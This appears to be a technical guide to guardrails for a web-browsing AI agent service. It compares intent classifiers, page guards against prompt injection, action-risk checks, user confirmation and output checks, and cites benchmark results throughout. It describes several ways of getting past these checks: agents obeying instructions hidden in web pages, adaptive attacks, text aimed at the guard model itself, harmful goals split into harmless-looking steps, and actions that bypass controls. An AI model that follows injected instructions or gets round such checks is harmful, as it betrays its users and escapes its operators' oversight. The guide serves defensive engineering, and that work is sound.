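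An override protects against a model that makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in the text. A hidden instruction might lead a model to accept a blocked site, but it cannot change the result of an exact comparison with a list. An override is also useful when the model introduces something new. For example, if the harness rewrites the user's request as a structured objective, running the address check again covers any address the rewrite added. The second check takes well under a millisecond, excluding name lookups.

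Temporal's example also shows a drawback of rule gates. The model labels a short promotional message as safe, but the rule blocks it because it contains an email address. That may be the right policy for a public comment page, but on a travel service the same rule would stop a user who asks the agent to email a hotel.

An override can only make a verdict stricter, so the whole system's false positive rate can't be lower than that of the rules. In Yang's harder test, the rules wrongly flagged 22.4% of harmless actions. When Yang let the model add flags to the rules' verdicts but not remove any, accuracy on this test was about 78%, compared with about 85% for the model alone. The example service should therefore limit overrides to suspended accounts, private network addresses, its block list and the few patterns it already trusts to block at the gate.

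## Choosing an intent classifier

The intent classifier receives every request that the rule gate passes on. In the example service, that is most of a million requests a day. The hardest cases are pairs of requests that look alike, such as (b) and (d).

A service can compare each request with stored examples, train a small classifier, use a guard model with a fixed list of harms, or prompt a general language model with its written policy. Most of these classifiers return a score, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

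Developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, or 100 on the percentage scale that many papers use.

### Similarity to stored examples

This design starts from a collection of labelled requests. An embedding model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The classifier converts a new request the same way, finds the nearest stored examples and returns their labels, along with how close they are.

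The method works well when the two kinds of text are very different. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) used it to clean a guard model's training data, which included machine translations of harmful requests. The translating model had sometimes refused and written an apology instead, so each translation was compared with 16 stored refusal phrases and discarded if the similarity exceeded 0.72. Refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so any threshold between 0.61 and 0.85 would have worked.

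Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject have no such gap between them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that learns from the vectors instead of looking up neighbours. Its fastest version caught 95.76% of harmful prompts and took about 38 milliseconds. But surrounding a harmful request with innocent-sounding wording moved its vector into the region between the harmful and harmless groups. The paper recommends lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 when an operator expects one particular type of disguised prompt. This would probably also flag many more harmless requests.

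Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit retrieves the stored intents most similar to the request, then has a language model choose among them, according to the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024). The extra model call can correct a poor match, but it adds delay.

With nearest-neighbour lookup, a policy change needs no training. A reviewer adds a few examples of a new scam, and the next request is compared with them. However, the method handles fine distinctions poorly. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested whether comparing sentence vectors could reveal that an answer contradicted its source passage, and the results were close to chance. Classifying intent is a different task, but the difference between sending unwanted messages and receiving them is just as fine. Yang's attempt to reuse verdicts from similar actions, described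 earlier, failed for much the same reason.

### A small fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is a language model that converts a whole text into a representation in one pass, without generating text. Developers add an output layer that turns this representation into a score for each label, then train the model on labelled requests.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) adapts an encoder with 322 million parameters, which is tiny by language-model standards. The encoder receives the request with an instruction to judge its safety, and returns probabilities for "safe" and "violation" that add up to 1. This took an average of 21.77 milliseconds on a Huawei accelerator chip. The full system, which first tries a classifier that needs less computation and runs on a CPU, was slower than the encoder alone, averaging 41.63 milliseconds in a live test.

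Chen tested whether the encoder could handle harmless legal questions that contain alarming words, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under Article 105 of the Criminal Law. The Chinese-language test set had 238 harmless questions and 369 violations. Without further training, the encoder wrongly flagged 85 of the harmless questions and missed 57 violations. After training on similar examples, it wrongly flagged one and missed six. An older kind of classifier, which counts words and applies decision trees, wrongly flagged 14 harmless questions and missed 14 violations.

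The untrained encoder appears to have based its risk estimates on vocabulary. The estimates stayed above 0.88 when Chen kept the alarming words and varied the phrasing that marked a text as an enquiry. The trained version estimated a risk of 0.003 for harmless enquiries and 0.992 for attacks.

Chen also tried a larger model that converts the request and the safety criteria into separate vectors and compares them, much as the similarity design does. It flagged 215 of the 238 harmless questions. Training only its output layers reduced that number to zero in one setting, so the labelled examples seem to have mattered more than the type of model.

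A classifier's scores are easier to use when they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of requests scored at 0.9 are violations. Chen's trained encoder was off by about 1 percentage point on average, and the word-counting classifier by 13. If a classifier is poorly calibrated, operators cannot tell what a threshold of 0.9 means without checking it against labelled traffic.

One false flag in 238 is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%. The result may also be too favorable because Chen removed only exact duplicates between the training and test sets, so reworded versions of the same question could have remained.

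The encoder was also much weaker outside its subject. Training on the legal material lowered its accuracy on 2,100 general safety questions from 60.3% to 56.8%, and its accuracy on offensive language from 55.3% to 46.7%. Mixing 458 general examples into the training raised overall accuracy to 65.1%. However, 1,406 of the 2,100 questions were safe, so a classifier that allowed everything would have scored 67%. Chen converted these items from multiple-choice questions, which may have made them unusually hard to judge. Even so, a shopping and travel service could not use this encoder as it stands.

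To change the policy, the service has to collect and label new examples and retrain the encoder. Chen's training runs took less than a minute, so nearly all the effort is in the labelling.

### Guard models with fixed harm categories

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, established the third design. Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to read a user's message or a model's reply, compare it with a list of harm categories and write a verdict. Newer models have overtaken it. *RealGuard* reports tests in which Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 each caught about 63% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for Roblox Guard 1.0.

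Current guard models return more than a yes or no. Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, labels a request safe, controversial or unsafe and names a type of harm (*SalamahBench*, 2026). The operator decides how to handle controversial requests. *RePolicy* (2026) counted them as unsafe in its tests. A consumer service that did so would block more harmless users than one that sent these requests for a second check.

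HaloGuard 1.0 returns a verdict, the main harm category, a confidence score and any further categories that apply. Each category has its own threshold, so a service can be strict about weapons and more lenient about legal advice.

The HaloGuard developers wrote a detailed policy and used language models to generate 1.26 million training requests from it. For each narrow type of harm, they generated a harmless counterpart with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. For instance, requests about setting fires have counterparts about investigating fires. About 35% of the training requests are harmful, 48% are harmless but borderline, and 17% are ordinary.

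The table gives the F1 scores for harmful requests that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports across seven public benchmarks.

| Guard model | Parameters | Average F1 | Lowest F1 on any benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 68.8 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 70.8 |
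| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 65.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 51.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 54.3 |

These are the developers' own figures, and their model ranks first. *GLiGuard* (2026), a comparison by another developer, also found that PolyGuard-Qwen scored highest on requests, averaging 89.4, and that the much larger ShieldGemma did worse than several small models. The GLiGuard model, a small classifier, scored 87.7 and was up to 16.6 times faster than the guard models built on large language models.

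A service should also check the false-positive rate before choosing the larger HaloGuard, because the report gives two different figures for it. The 4-billion-parameter version's rate is 3.5% in the summary but 4.7% in the results section. The small version's rate is 4.3%, so the larger model may be slightly better or slightly worse on harmless requests.

A high F1 score on a benchmark can also overstate how well a classifier will do on live traffic. The small HaloGuard caught 90.5% of harmful requests in these tests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, the example service would catch 905 harmful requests a day and flag about 43,000 harmless ones. Only 2% of the flags would be right, and the F1 score would fall from 91 to about 4. Real results would probably be better, because benchmarks include many harmless requests that sound dangerous, while most of the service's users are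 looking for hotels or shoes. But the service can only learn its own rate by running the classifier on its own traffic.

Fixed categories are awkward for a web agent because developers chose most of them with chat in mind. A list may include harassment but have no category for opening several accounts to reach the same person. Sources disagree about how far an operator can change the list. Dong and colleagues write that an operator can adapt the original Llama Guard by supplying other categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists every Llama Guard version as not accepting custom categories. An operator can edit the list in the instructions, but a model trained on one set of categories may not apply a different set reliably. The dependable way to change the policy is to train the model on new data.

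Reported delays vary widely and are a poor guide to the design itself. Chen's comparison puts older guard models at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds, many times longer than Uber's, but the difference depends largely on the hardware, the length of the request and how many words the model has to write.

### A general model given the written policy

In the fourth design, a general-purpose language model receives the policy and the request and returns a verdict. It can also return a category, a confidence score and its reasons. Operators can change the policy by editing its text, but they have to rerun their test cases after each edit, because new wording in one rule can change how the model applies another.

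A confidence score that a model writes in its answer is not a measured probability. The service's operators have to use labelled cases to find out how often verdicts scored "0.9" are right.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (April 2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues compared this design with small classifiers, guard models and commercial moderation services. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the services they tested. They gave each general model three versions of the instructions. The simple version listed ten types of violation, the detailed version defined them with examples, and the reasoning version also told the model to work through four steps before deciding.

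The table shows some of their results. PHTest consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and WildJailbreak tests resistance to disguised harmful prompts. The delays were measured in the tests on harmless prompts.

| Check | Delay | F1 on PHTest | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt iad-v3 (small classifier) | 0.04 s | 0.819 | 0.857 |
| Azure Content Safety (moderation service) | 0.07 s | 1.000 | 0.162 |
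| Llama Guard (guard model) | 1.54 s | 0.971 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o, simple | 0.97 s | 0.975 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 1.27 s | 0.962 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 4.30 s | 0.956 | 0.897 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple | 2.16 s | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed | 4.01 s | 0.867 | 0.927 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning | 7.88 s | 0.857 | 0.895 |

F1 doesn't directly show how many users these checks would affect. If every prompt in PHTest counts as harmless, GPT-4o's score of 0.975 means that it wrongly flagged about 5% of them, and iad-v3's score of 0.819 means that it flagged about 31%. Azure's perfect score on PHTest is less impressive given its result on WildJailbreak, because a check that hardly flags anything will also let harmless prompts through.

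Writing the policy out in detail helped more than asking for reasoning. Three of the four general models that Kumar and colleagues tested did better on WildJailbreak with detailed instructions than with reasoning instructions, which took two to five times as long. All four scored lower on PHTest with reasoning instructions than with simple ones. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless say that detailed instructions and reasoning improve the handling of borderline cases.

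The general models in this comparison are now old, and the delays are out of date. Several developers have since trained smaller models to apply whatever policy an operator supplies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) names three: GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Shieldstral.

*Shieldstral* (2026) tested how well such models adapt to new policies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 94.1%, but it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, reached 91.3% and returns a score from a single output token. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that its model took about 33 milliseconds to check text against a custom policy, handling one request at a time. Turning on reasoning slowed the model and did not consistently improve its F1. These are again developers' figures, but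 they suggest a service no longer has to wait seconds for a classifier with an editable policy.

Explanations are still valuable to a human reviewer or a user who appeals. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard can provide them without delaying every request. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes the model as giving its decision in the first token and writing an explanation only on demand. In their own tests, the developers set the threshold for harmful content at a score of 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for answers (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026).

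For the example service, a small model that accepts a written policy looks like the best starting point. The service's rules will change as people find new uses for the agent, and it won't have thousands of labelled examples at launch. If the policy stabilises and labelled traffic accumulates, a fine-tuned encoder could become the cheaper choice.

### Harmful tasks divided into harmless steps

Most of these tests put the whole harmful purpose into one request. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) instead contains 2,653 tasks in which no single step looks harmful. The tasks are for agents that use terminals, files and other software. Each pursues a harmful goal through a series of plausible steps, such as inspecting a file, fixing an error and filling in a missing value.

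One experiment tested four guard models on the text of the task alone, with no record of what an agent did. The models were given only the first step, then the first step with the later steps added. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each model flagged.

| Guard model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.11% | 11.61% | 22.04% | 27.03% |
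| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 2.30% | 5.28% | 11.46% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.36% | 3.58% | 9.52% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.87% | 3.51% | 10.32% | 16.21% |

The figures for the first step are low partly because the team that built the benchmark required each step to look legitimate. No classifier can detect a purpose that isn't in the text yet, and one that flagged many of these openings would also flag people who really are fixing an error.

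The last column is more worrying because the guard models were given every step and still missed at least 73% of the tasks. Qwen3Guard did no better with 8 billion parameters than with 0.6 billion, so Feng and colleagues blame the training data rather than model size. That is plausible, since guard models learn mainly from requests for harmful text, and these tasks involve build scripts and configuration files. Feng and colleagues didn't test any models that accept a written policy, which might do better if given rules about such actions.

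The reported results include no false-positive rate, so Llama Guard 3 may have recognised more of the harmful tasks, or it may just flag technical instructions more often. The benchmark consists of computing tasks, so 27% is not an estimate for a shopping agent.

Signs of harm seem to appear earlier in the agent's behaviour than in the text. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B running in three agent systems, a judge found harmful behaviour in 23% to 34% of runs after the first step alone. The comparison is not quite fair to the guard models, because the judge had been told the harmful goal. Still, a service has reason to treat a pass from the intent classifier as provisional.

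### Conversation and account history

The user in (b) could split his task in the same way, asking first for the woman's address, then for new email accounts, then for a message to be sent. A classifier that receives the whole conversation can connect the three requests. AgentHazard offers some support for this, since Llama Guard 3 flagged about five times as many tasks after three steps as after one.

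Long conversations may not fit into a guard model. According to HaloGuard, most such models accept only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (word fragments). HaloGuard splits longer inputs into overlapping windows, checks each one and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. This catches a harmful passage wherever it appears. But because the model judges each window separately, it would not connect the address in (b) with the message if they fell into different windows. A service could instead keep a short running list of what the user has asked for, with names and addresses intact, and send it with each new request.

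An account's history affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose a classifier has the small HaloGuard's error rates. For a typical user of the example service, who makes one harmful request in a thousand, a flag has a 2% chance of being correct. For an account in a group where one request in ten is harmful, the chance is 70%, assuming the error rates stay the same. The service could reasonably block the flagged request from the second account and look more closely at the one from the first.

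That only works if the history records useful evidence, such as reviewers' confirmed findings, the number of accounts a user has asked the agent to open, and repeated attempts to reach one person. Earlier flags are not useful evidence, because most of them are wrong and counting them would lead to further mistakes. The woman in (d) may have asked several times about threats, fake accounts and blocked numbers, so a history that merely counted sensitive subjects would make her look more dangerous than the man pursuing her.

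### Requests (b), (c) and (d)

A classifier that follows a written policy needs a rule that distinguishes the two sides of harassment. For the example service, it might say:

> Block requests to find or contact someone who is avoiding the user or has cut off contact with them. A request for both the person's new address and new accounts to message them from is strong evidence of this. Allow requests from people who are receiving unwanted contact, including requests for help reporting accounts, keeping evidence or getting a court order.

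Under this rule, the classifier should block (b), even though the user never says that the woman is avoiding him. If the policy banned only "harassment", a model might allow the request because it contains no threat or insult.

Request (d) should pass. A similarity search is most likely to fail here, since the nearest stored example may well be a request like (b). An encoder or guard model needs training pairs that use almost the same words but change the roles. The service should keep several versions of (d) in its test set, including some written in a hurry or in poor English, because a woman in her position may not explain herself clearly.

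The classifier should let (c) through, since nothing in its wording suggests that anyone wants a timetable of the organiser's day. A threshold low enough to catch (c) would also block ordinary questions about landlords, job candidates and local politicians. The classifier can still record that the request concerns a named private person, so that the exchange check examines the answer for her address, movements and daily routine.

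## Checking pages and actions while the agent works

The request check and the output check each run once, and a web agent does most of its work between them. In *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents took about nine steps per task on 802 harmless browser tasks. At each step, the model received a page that someone outside the service may have written, and its next action took effect on the site immediately. The request check has finished by then, and the output check runs too late to stop the agent from placing an order or sending a message.

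### Screening pages for hidden instructions

The usual design is a second model that checks each page alongside the agent. In *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the harness sends the screenshot and visible text to both models at once. While the agent chooses its next action, the guard model checks the page for injected instructions. If the guard finds none, the harness performs the action. If it flags the page, the harness asks the user whether to continue and ends the task if the user declines.

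Chen and colleagues separated the two jobs because an agent working on a task prioritizes finishing it. In their tests on three sites, two agents without a guard followed 17% to 97% of the injected instructions, and a warning in the agent's own instructions made no consistent difference. With the guard, no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded on any site. Cao and colleagues also report that 5% to 13% of attacks got past the same guard on a messaging site and an email site. Those results are more worrying because anyone can put text into an inbox by sending a message.

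An overlapping team built WARD to reduce false alarms. The team collected pages from 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms and made paired versions of them. One version contained an attack in a place such as a pop-up, banner or comment, and the other contained harmless text in the same kind of place. Because the location doesn't distinguish the two versions, a guard trained on both has to learn to recognize what an attacker wants the agent to do. The training set had 177,585 examples, compared with 5,375 for WebAgentGuard.

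The table gives Cao and colleagues' results for both guards. They measured false alarms and lost tasks by running the 802 harmless tasks with three agent models.

| Guard model | Parameters | False alarms per step | Tasks lost | Time per page | Pop-up attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard | 4 billion | 5.1–7.2% | 5.9–9.0% | 8.81–9.65 s | 37.6% |
| WebAgentGuard | 8 billion | 11.6–13.6% | 7.9–11.5% | 9.63–10.03 s | 76.1% |
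| WARD | 0.8 billion | 0.20–0.35% | 0.25–0.37% | 2.24–2.37 s | 100% |
| WARD | 2 billion | 0.22–0.25% | 0.25–0.38% | 2.37–2.45 s | 100% |

If false alarms are independent across steps, a harmless nine-step task has a 2% to 3% chance of triggering at least one with WARD and a 37% to 73% chance with WebAgentGuard. Even at a rate of 0.25% per step, the example service's million daily tasks would produce about 22,500 false alarms. The share of lost tasks is much lower than these chances, partly because a false alarm cannot spoil a task the agent would have failed anyway. The share of lost tasks therefore understates how many users would get a needless warning.

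The two papers report different speeds for WebAgentGuard. Chen and colleagues measured 2.15 seconds for the smaller version and 3.24 for the larger one, roughly a quarter to a third of the times in the table. Both teams used the same type of processor, so the difference probably lies in how they ran the models. The guard runs in parallel with the agent, so it causes a delay only when it takes longer than the agent's step. The agents in Cao and colleagues' tests took between 3.64 and 11.99 seconds per step, so a guard that finishes in two or three seconds would add no delay, while one that takes nine or ten would hold up most of them. A service should time the guard on its own machines, and again whenever it moves to a faster agent.

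Near-perfect scores on a fixed test set don't measure how well a guard resists an attacker who keeps trying. When Cao and colleagues let an attacking model revise each attack up to ten times, it got past WARD on about 3% to 6% of the test pages. They also tested WARD with PIArena, another group's framework for text attacks, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompts in response to the defence. About 3% of those attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 46% to 92% against three other defences.

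Hostile text can also target the guard that processes it. When Cao and colleagues added text addressed to the guard, the smaller WebAgentGuard caught as few as 2.5% of pop-up attacks. WARD still caught them all because its training had included similar attempts. Chrome's action check, described earlier, reduces this risk because it receives no page text.

A service cannot simply reuse its intent classifier for this job. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which applies a written policy, caught 41% of the attacks in WARD's own test set and none of the pop-up attacks. Large general models did much better, but some flagged too many harmless pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 97% of the attacks in WARD's test set, and its scores imply that it also flagged about 17% of the harmless pages.

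WARD looks for instructions that a person could read on the page or in its code. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss attacks that alter the image imperceptibly. It is also not designed to notice a box that a shop has ticked in advance, because the box gives the agent no instruction. The service has to catch such boxes when the agent is about to act.

### Rating actions by their consequences

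An action check has to sit at a point that every action passes through. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that can affect the browser only through a single function, which is a natural place for the check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook in the harness that holds each action until the policy decision comes back. Because the hook is outside the model, the check still runs when a page leads the agent to request a forbidden action.

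Unlike a page guard, an action check cannot start until the agent has proposed an action, so its delay adds to the agent's own. A service can reduce this delay by using fixed rules to approve routine actions, such as scrolling, and sending only the others to a model.

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a dataset for training and testing such a model. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with WebAgentGuard. Trained annotators explored 193 websites for up to an hour each, recorded actions that change something and rated their consequences. Reviewers then checked the labels. The dataset has 4,939 actions at three levels:

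| Level | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing lasting | Searching a site; typing a review without posting it |
| Low | Minor, reversible and limited to the user | Adding an item to a cart; logging out |
| High | Significant or irreversible, or affecting other people | Sending an email; posting a review; deleting an account |

The first row needs an exception for sensitive data, which OpenAI's developer guide, as noted earlier, treats as sent once the agent types it.

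Zheng and colleagues tested models on several kinds of unfamiliar material. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that judges a screenshot with the target button marked. Accuracy is the share of actions that the model assigned to the right level.

| Test set | Accuracy, untuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned | High-risk recall, untuned | High-risk recall, fine-tuned |
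|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions, mostly on familiar sites | 39.0% | 86.7% | 20.2% | 83.2% |
| New sites in familiar domains | 42.8% | 87.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| New domains | 38.3% | 75.2% | 22.3% | 66.8% |
| Rarely visited sites | 26.6% | 84.6% | 14.0% | 86.0% |

Larger models did not make up for the lack of training. Given the same screenshots, GPT-4o caught 24% to 48% of high-risk actions. GPT-4o-mini caught 64% to 80%, but it correctly labelled no more than 22% of low-risk actions, presumably because it rated many of them as high-risk. These models are old, and newer ones may do better without training.

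The fine-tuned model did worst on the domains that Zheng and colleagues held out of training, social media and entertainment, where it missed a third of the high-risk actions. The agent in request (b) might well send its messages through a social media site, so the example service would need training examples from such sites. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in 20 would go through.

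The models also overestimated the risk of some steps. They often flagged steps in the middle of a form, such as a passport application, although nothing happens until the applicant submits it. One model rated a click on "Checkout" as high-risk, although the click did not place an order. A user who gets a warning at "Checkout" may not read the next one at "Place order", when the purchase is made.

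### Comparing actions with the task and the policy

A risk level reflects what an action does, not whether the user wanted it. For example, "Place order" is high-risk whether the user asked to buy the item or only asked for its price.

*IntentGuard* (Cong, Qiao and colleagues) compares the agent's plan, and then each action, with the user's original words. In tests with simulated tools, this reduced the share of prompt injections that succeeded from 71% to about 6%, and the agent still completed about 76% of harmless tasks, close to its rate without the guardrail. The method adds two model calls for the plan and two for each action, so a ten-step task needs about 22 extra calls, or more if the agent has to revise its plan.

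An action can match the task and still do something the user never agreed to. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a defence that also checks the current state of the page, such as selected options and saved settings. If a click would have an unauthorised result, the defence first changes the setting that would cause it, for example by clearing a ticked box. It then verifies the change on the live page.

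A list of permitted tools is not enough for a similar reason. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which the agent used only permitted tools but broke the policy through what it did with them or the conditions in which it used them. A guard model trained on such cases cut successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with writing the policy into the agent's instructions, and it rejected fewer harmless requests. More than half of the attacks that succeeded against the instructions would still have got through.

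Text that the agent is about to type needs particular attention because it may go straight to another person. Invariant Labs' *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* (2025) describes two checks that both use the agent's underlying model. One judges the user's task without any web content. The other judges each piece of text before the agent enters it in a form. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the agent behaved harmfully in 67 with neither check, 38 with only the typed-text check and none with both.

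The zero is less impressive than it looks, partly because many of the requests stated their harmful purpose openly, which made them easy for the task check to catch. Invariant Labs tested no harmless tasks, so a check that blocked everything would also have scored zero. Invariant Labs also counted a run as safe whenever a check stopped the agent, even if the agent had already done some harm.

The typed-text check needs the user's request as well as the typed text. In one case, a user asked the agent to pose as a vendor and email a manager for sensitive project details. The email was polite and contained nothing harmful in itself, and only the request revealed the deception, so the check let the email through.

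A check can also compare a task's trajectory, the whole record of the task, with a written policy. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduces PolicyGuard-4B, a small guard model, and a benchmark of 60,000 policy-trajectory pairs. Some tests provide the whole trajectory and others only its opening steps. The paper reports that PolicyGuard-4B outperformed strong open and proprietary models, did well on both kinds of test and remained accurate on domains it wasn't trained on.

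The tests on partial trajectories are more relevant to blocking, because a violation in a finished trajectory has already happened. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* gives the example of an agent that successfully places an order but exceeds the budget. No check could predict that from the agent's first search, so the service has to run the check again when the cart displays a total.

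### Asking the user

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on critical actions. It always asked before it changed someone's access to a document or completed a financial transaction, and it asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

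These confirmations depend on the agent's own model. A service can make them a guardrail by moving them into the harness, which then waits for the user's approval before any action the check flags, whatever the model has decided. OpenAI already enforces one kind of supervision automatically. ChatGPT agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as email or bank accounts, if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

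Some later products do more than ask the user to confirm a purchase. Chrome's auto browse may hand the payment to the user, and Claude in Chrome makes no purchases. A user who only has to confirm may click "Yes" without reading, but making the payment requires looking at the checkout page.

OpenAI's figures measure how often the agent asked, but they don't measure how carefully people read the question. A useful question states the consequence, such as the amount and the recipient, and appears rarely enough that people still notice it. If a page guard had the false-alarm rate that Cao and colleagues found for WebAgentGuard, it would question the user in more than a third of harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues found that letting users give a flagged page one-time approval recovered part of the lost performance. In their experiment, the user always recognised a harmless page, but real users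 may not.

Asking the user to confirm an action doesn't protect the woman in (b), because the user is the man who wants to reach her. OpenAI relies instead on trained refusals, supervision on sensitive sites, blocked websites and action against accounts to deal with users who ask for something harmful.

### Measuring which actions a check sees

These checks work only if the agent's actions pass through them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure how often that happens. It compares the control's own log of decisions with an independent record from the operating system's kernel, the part that handles files, processes and network connections. An action is "checked" if the control made a decision about it, and "bypassed" if it took effect without one. It is "prevented" if something other than the policy stopped it, such as a network block.

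Each run replayed the same 15 actions without a language model, so that differences between runs came from the controls. Before each measurement, the control had to refuse a test action that the policy prohibited and log the refusal, because a control that was still starting up would have seemed to have gaps.

One arrangement combined checks inside the harness with a gateway, a separate checkpoint between the harness and its tools. It checked 7 of the 15 actions, all of them tool calls. The other eight, which included direct network connections, file writes and access to stored credentials, took effect without a decision. A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight, but missed one network action and all the tool calls. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The gateway added no coverage to the harness checks because both checked the same tool calls.

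Toyoda and colleagues tested general agent harnesses, not web agents, and their 15 actions used only 4 of the 15 routes through which they think an agent can act. Their method counts an action as "checked" if a control had the chance to decide on it, even if the decision was wrong, so a service still needs to test the decisions.

The example service could adapt the method by building a test shop that logs every order, message and upload it receives. The harness would replay a fixed set of actions in the shop, including clicks, key presses, uploads and visits to a web address. Any entry in the shop's log without a matching decision from the action check would reveal a gap in the check's coverage.

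The test should cover every tool the agent can use, including those outside the browser. ChatGPT agent, for instance, can run commands in a terminal. At launch, OpenAI limited the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets. In Toyoda and colleagues' terms, that limit prevents other connections whether or not a check covers the command.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks the example service to buy a particular cabin suitcase if it costs less than $120 with delivery. The suitcase and delivery come to $104, but the shop has ticked a box that adds a $12 monthly membership.

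| Proposed action | What the checks find | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open the product page | No injected instruction on the page | Continue |
| Add the suitcase to the cart | Low risk and easy to reverse | Perform it |
| Click "Checkout" | Opens a form without placing an order | Perform it without asking |
| Enter the delivery address | Personal data, but the order requires it and the user chose the shop | Perform it |
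| Click "Place order" | High risk, and the order includes a membership | Clear the box, then ask the user |

The total with the membership is $116, so a check that compared only the price with the limit would have allowed the order. The action check has to compare each item in the order with the request. After clearing the membership box, the harness asks the user to approve a payment of $104 to the named shop for the suitcase and delivery, with the return terms.

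The user may take ten minutes to answer, and the price or the contents of the cart could change in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this gap between checking an action and performing it. Checking the page again just before the click reduces the risk substantially but does not remove it, since the page can still change during the click. The paper therefore proposes that browsers perform an action only if the approved conditions still hold.

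Until browsers can do that, the harness should check the total and the items immediately before it clicks, and ask the user again if anything differs from what they approved. It should also read the shop's order confirmation afterwards, so that the user can try to cancel if the amount is wrong.

### The messages in request (b)

Suppose the user in (b) worded his request vaguely and the intent classifier allowed it. The agent has found the woman's new address and opened an email account. It proposes to send her the message "I hope you like your new flat."

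Most of the checks would allow the agent to send this message. The pages the agent has visited contain no injected instructions, and the user asked it to send the message, so comparing the action with the task would reveal no problem. The wording is friendly, so a check on the typed text alone would probably pass it, as it passed the email from the false vendor. A risk model should rate the action as high risk, but if the only response is to ask the user, he will approve it.

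The trajectory provides better evidence than the intent classifier had: a search for a named person's new address, a newly opened account and a message to that person from the account. A policy check can apply the rule that the service wrote for the classifier to this evidence. The service should hold the first message while it decides, because that message alone would tell the woman that he has found her.

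If someone has blocked one account, the harness should refuse to contact them from another. It can enforce this rule without a model by keeping a list of the accounts it has opened and the people it has contacted from each. A broader ban on messages from any new account would also stop people who register on a rental site to write to a landlord.

The agent working for the woman in (d) could produce a similar trajectory. It may visit the man's profiles, fill in several forms and enter text that quotes his threats, but the forms go to the site's abuse team, not to him. The action check has to cover the recipient as well as the text. Otherwise it may block her report because it quotes his threats.

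## Checking the answer before it reaches the user

Once the agent has finished its answer, the service has the complete text, the sources behind it and the agent's trajectory, which no earlier check had. This is why an output check handles the timetable in request (c).

### What the check receives

A service can run the check on the answer alone, the answer with the request, or the whole trajectory, which includes both. Each addition brings in text that can cause the check to make errors, so a smaller input works better in some cases.

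Suppose a user asks for a neighbour's address and the hours when she is out, and adds that he is her carer and she has agreed. The service can't verify this, but a check that reads the request may accept it anyway. A check that reads only the answer finds a home address next to the times when nobody is in, and withholds both.

Some answers are hard to judge without the question. "Tuesdays and Thursdays, until about nine" could be a library's opening hours or the evenings when a house is empty. An exchange check, which Anthropic has also built for its Claude models, can distinguish the two because it processes the question along with the answer.

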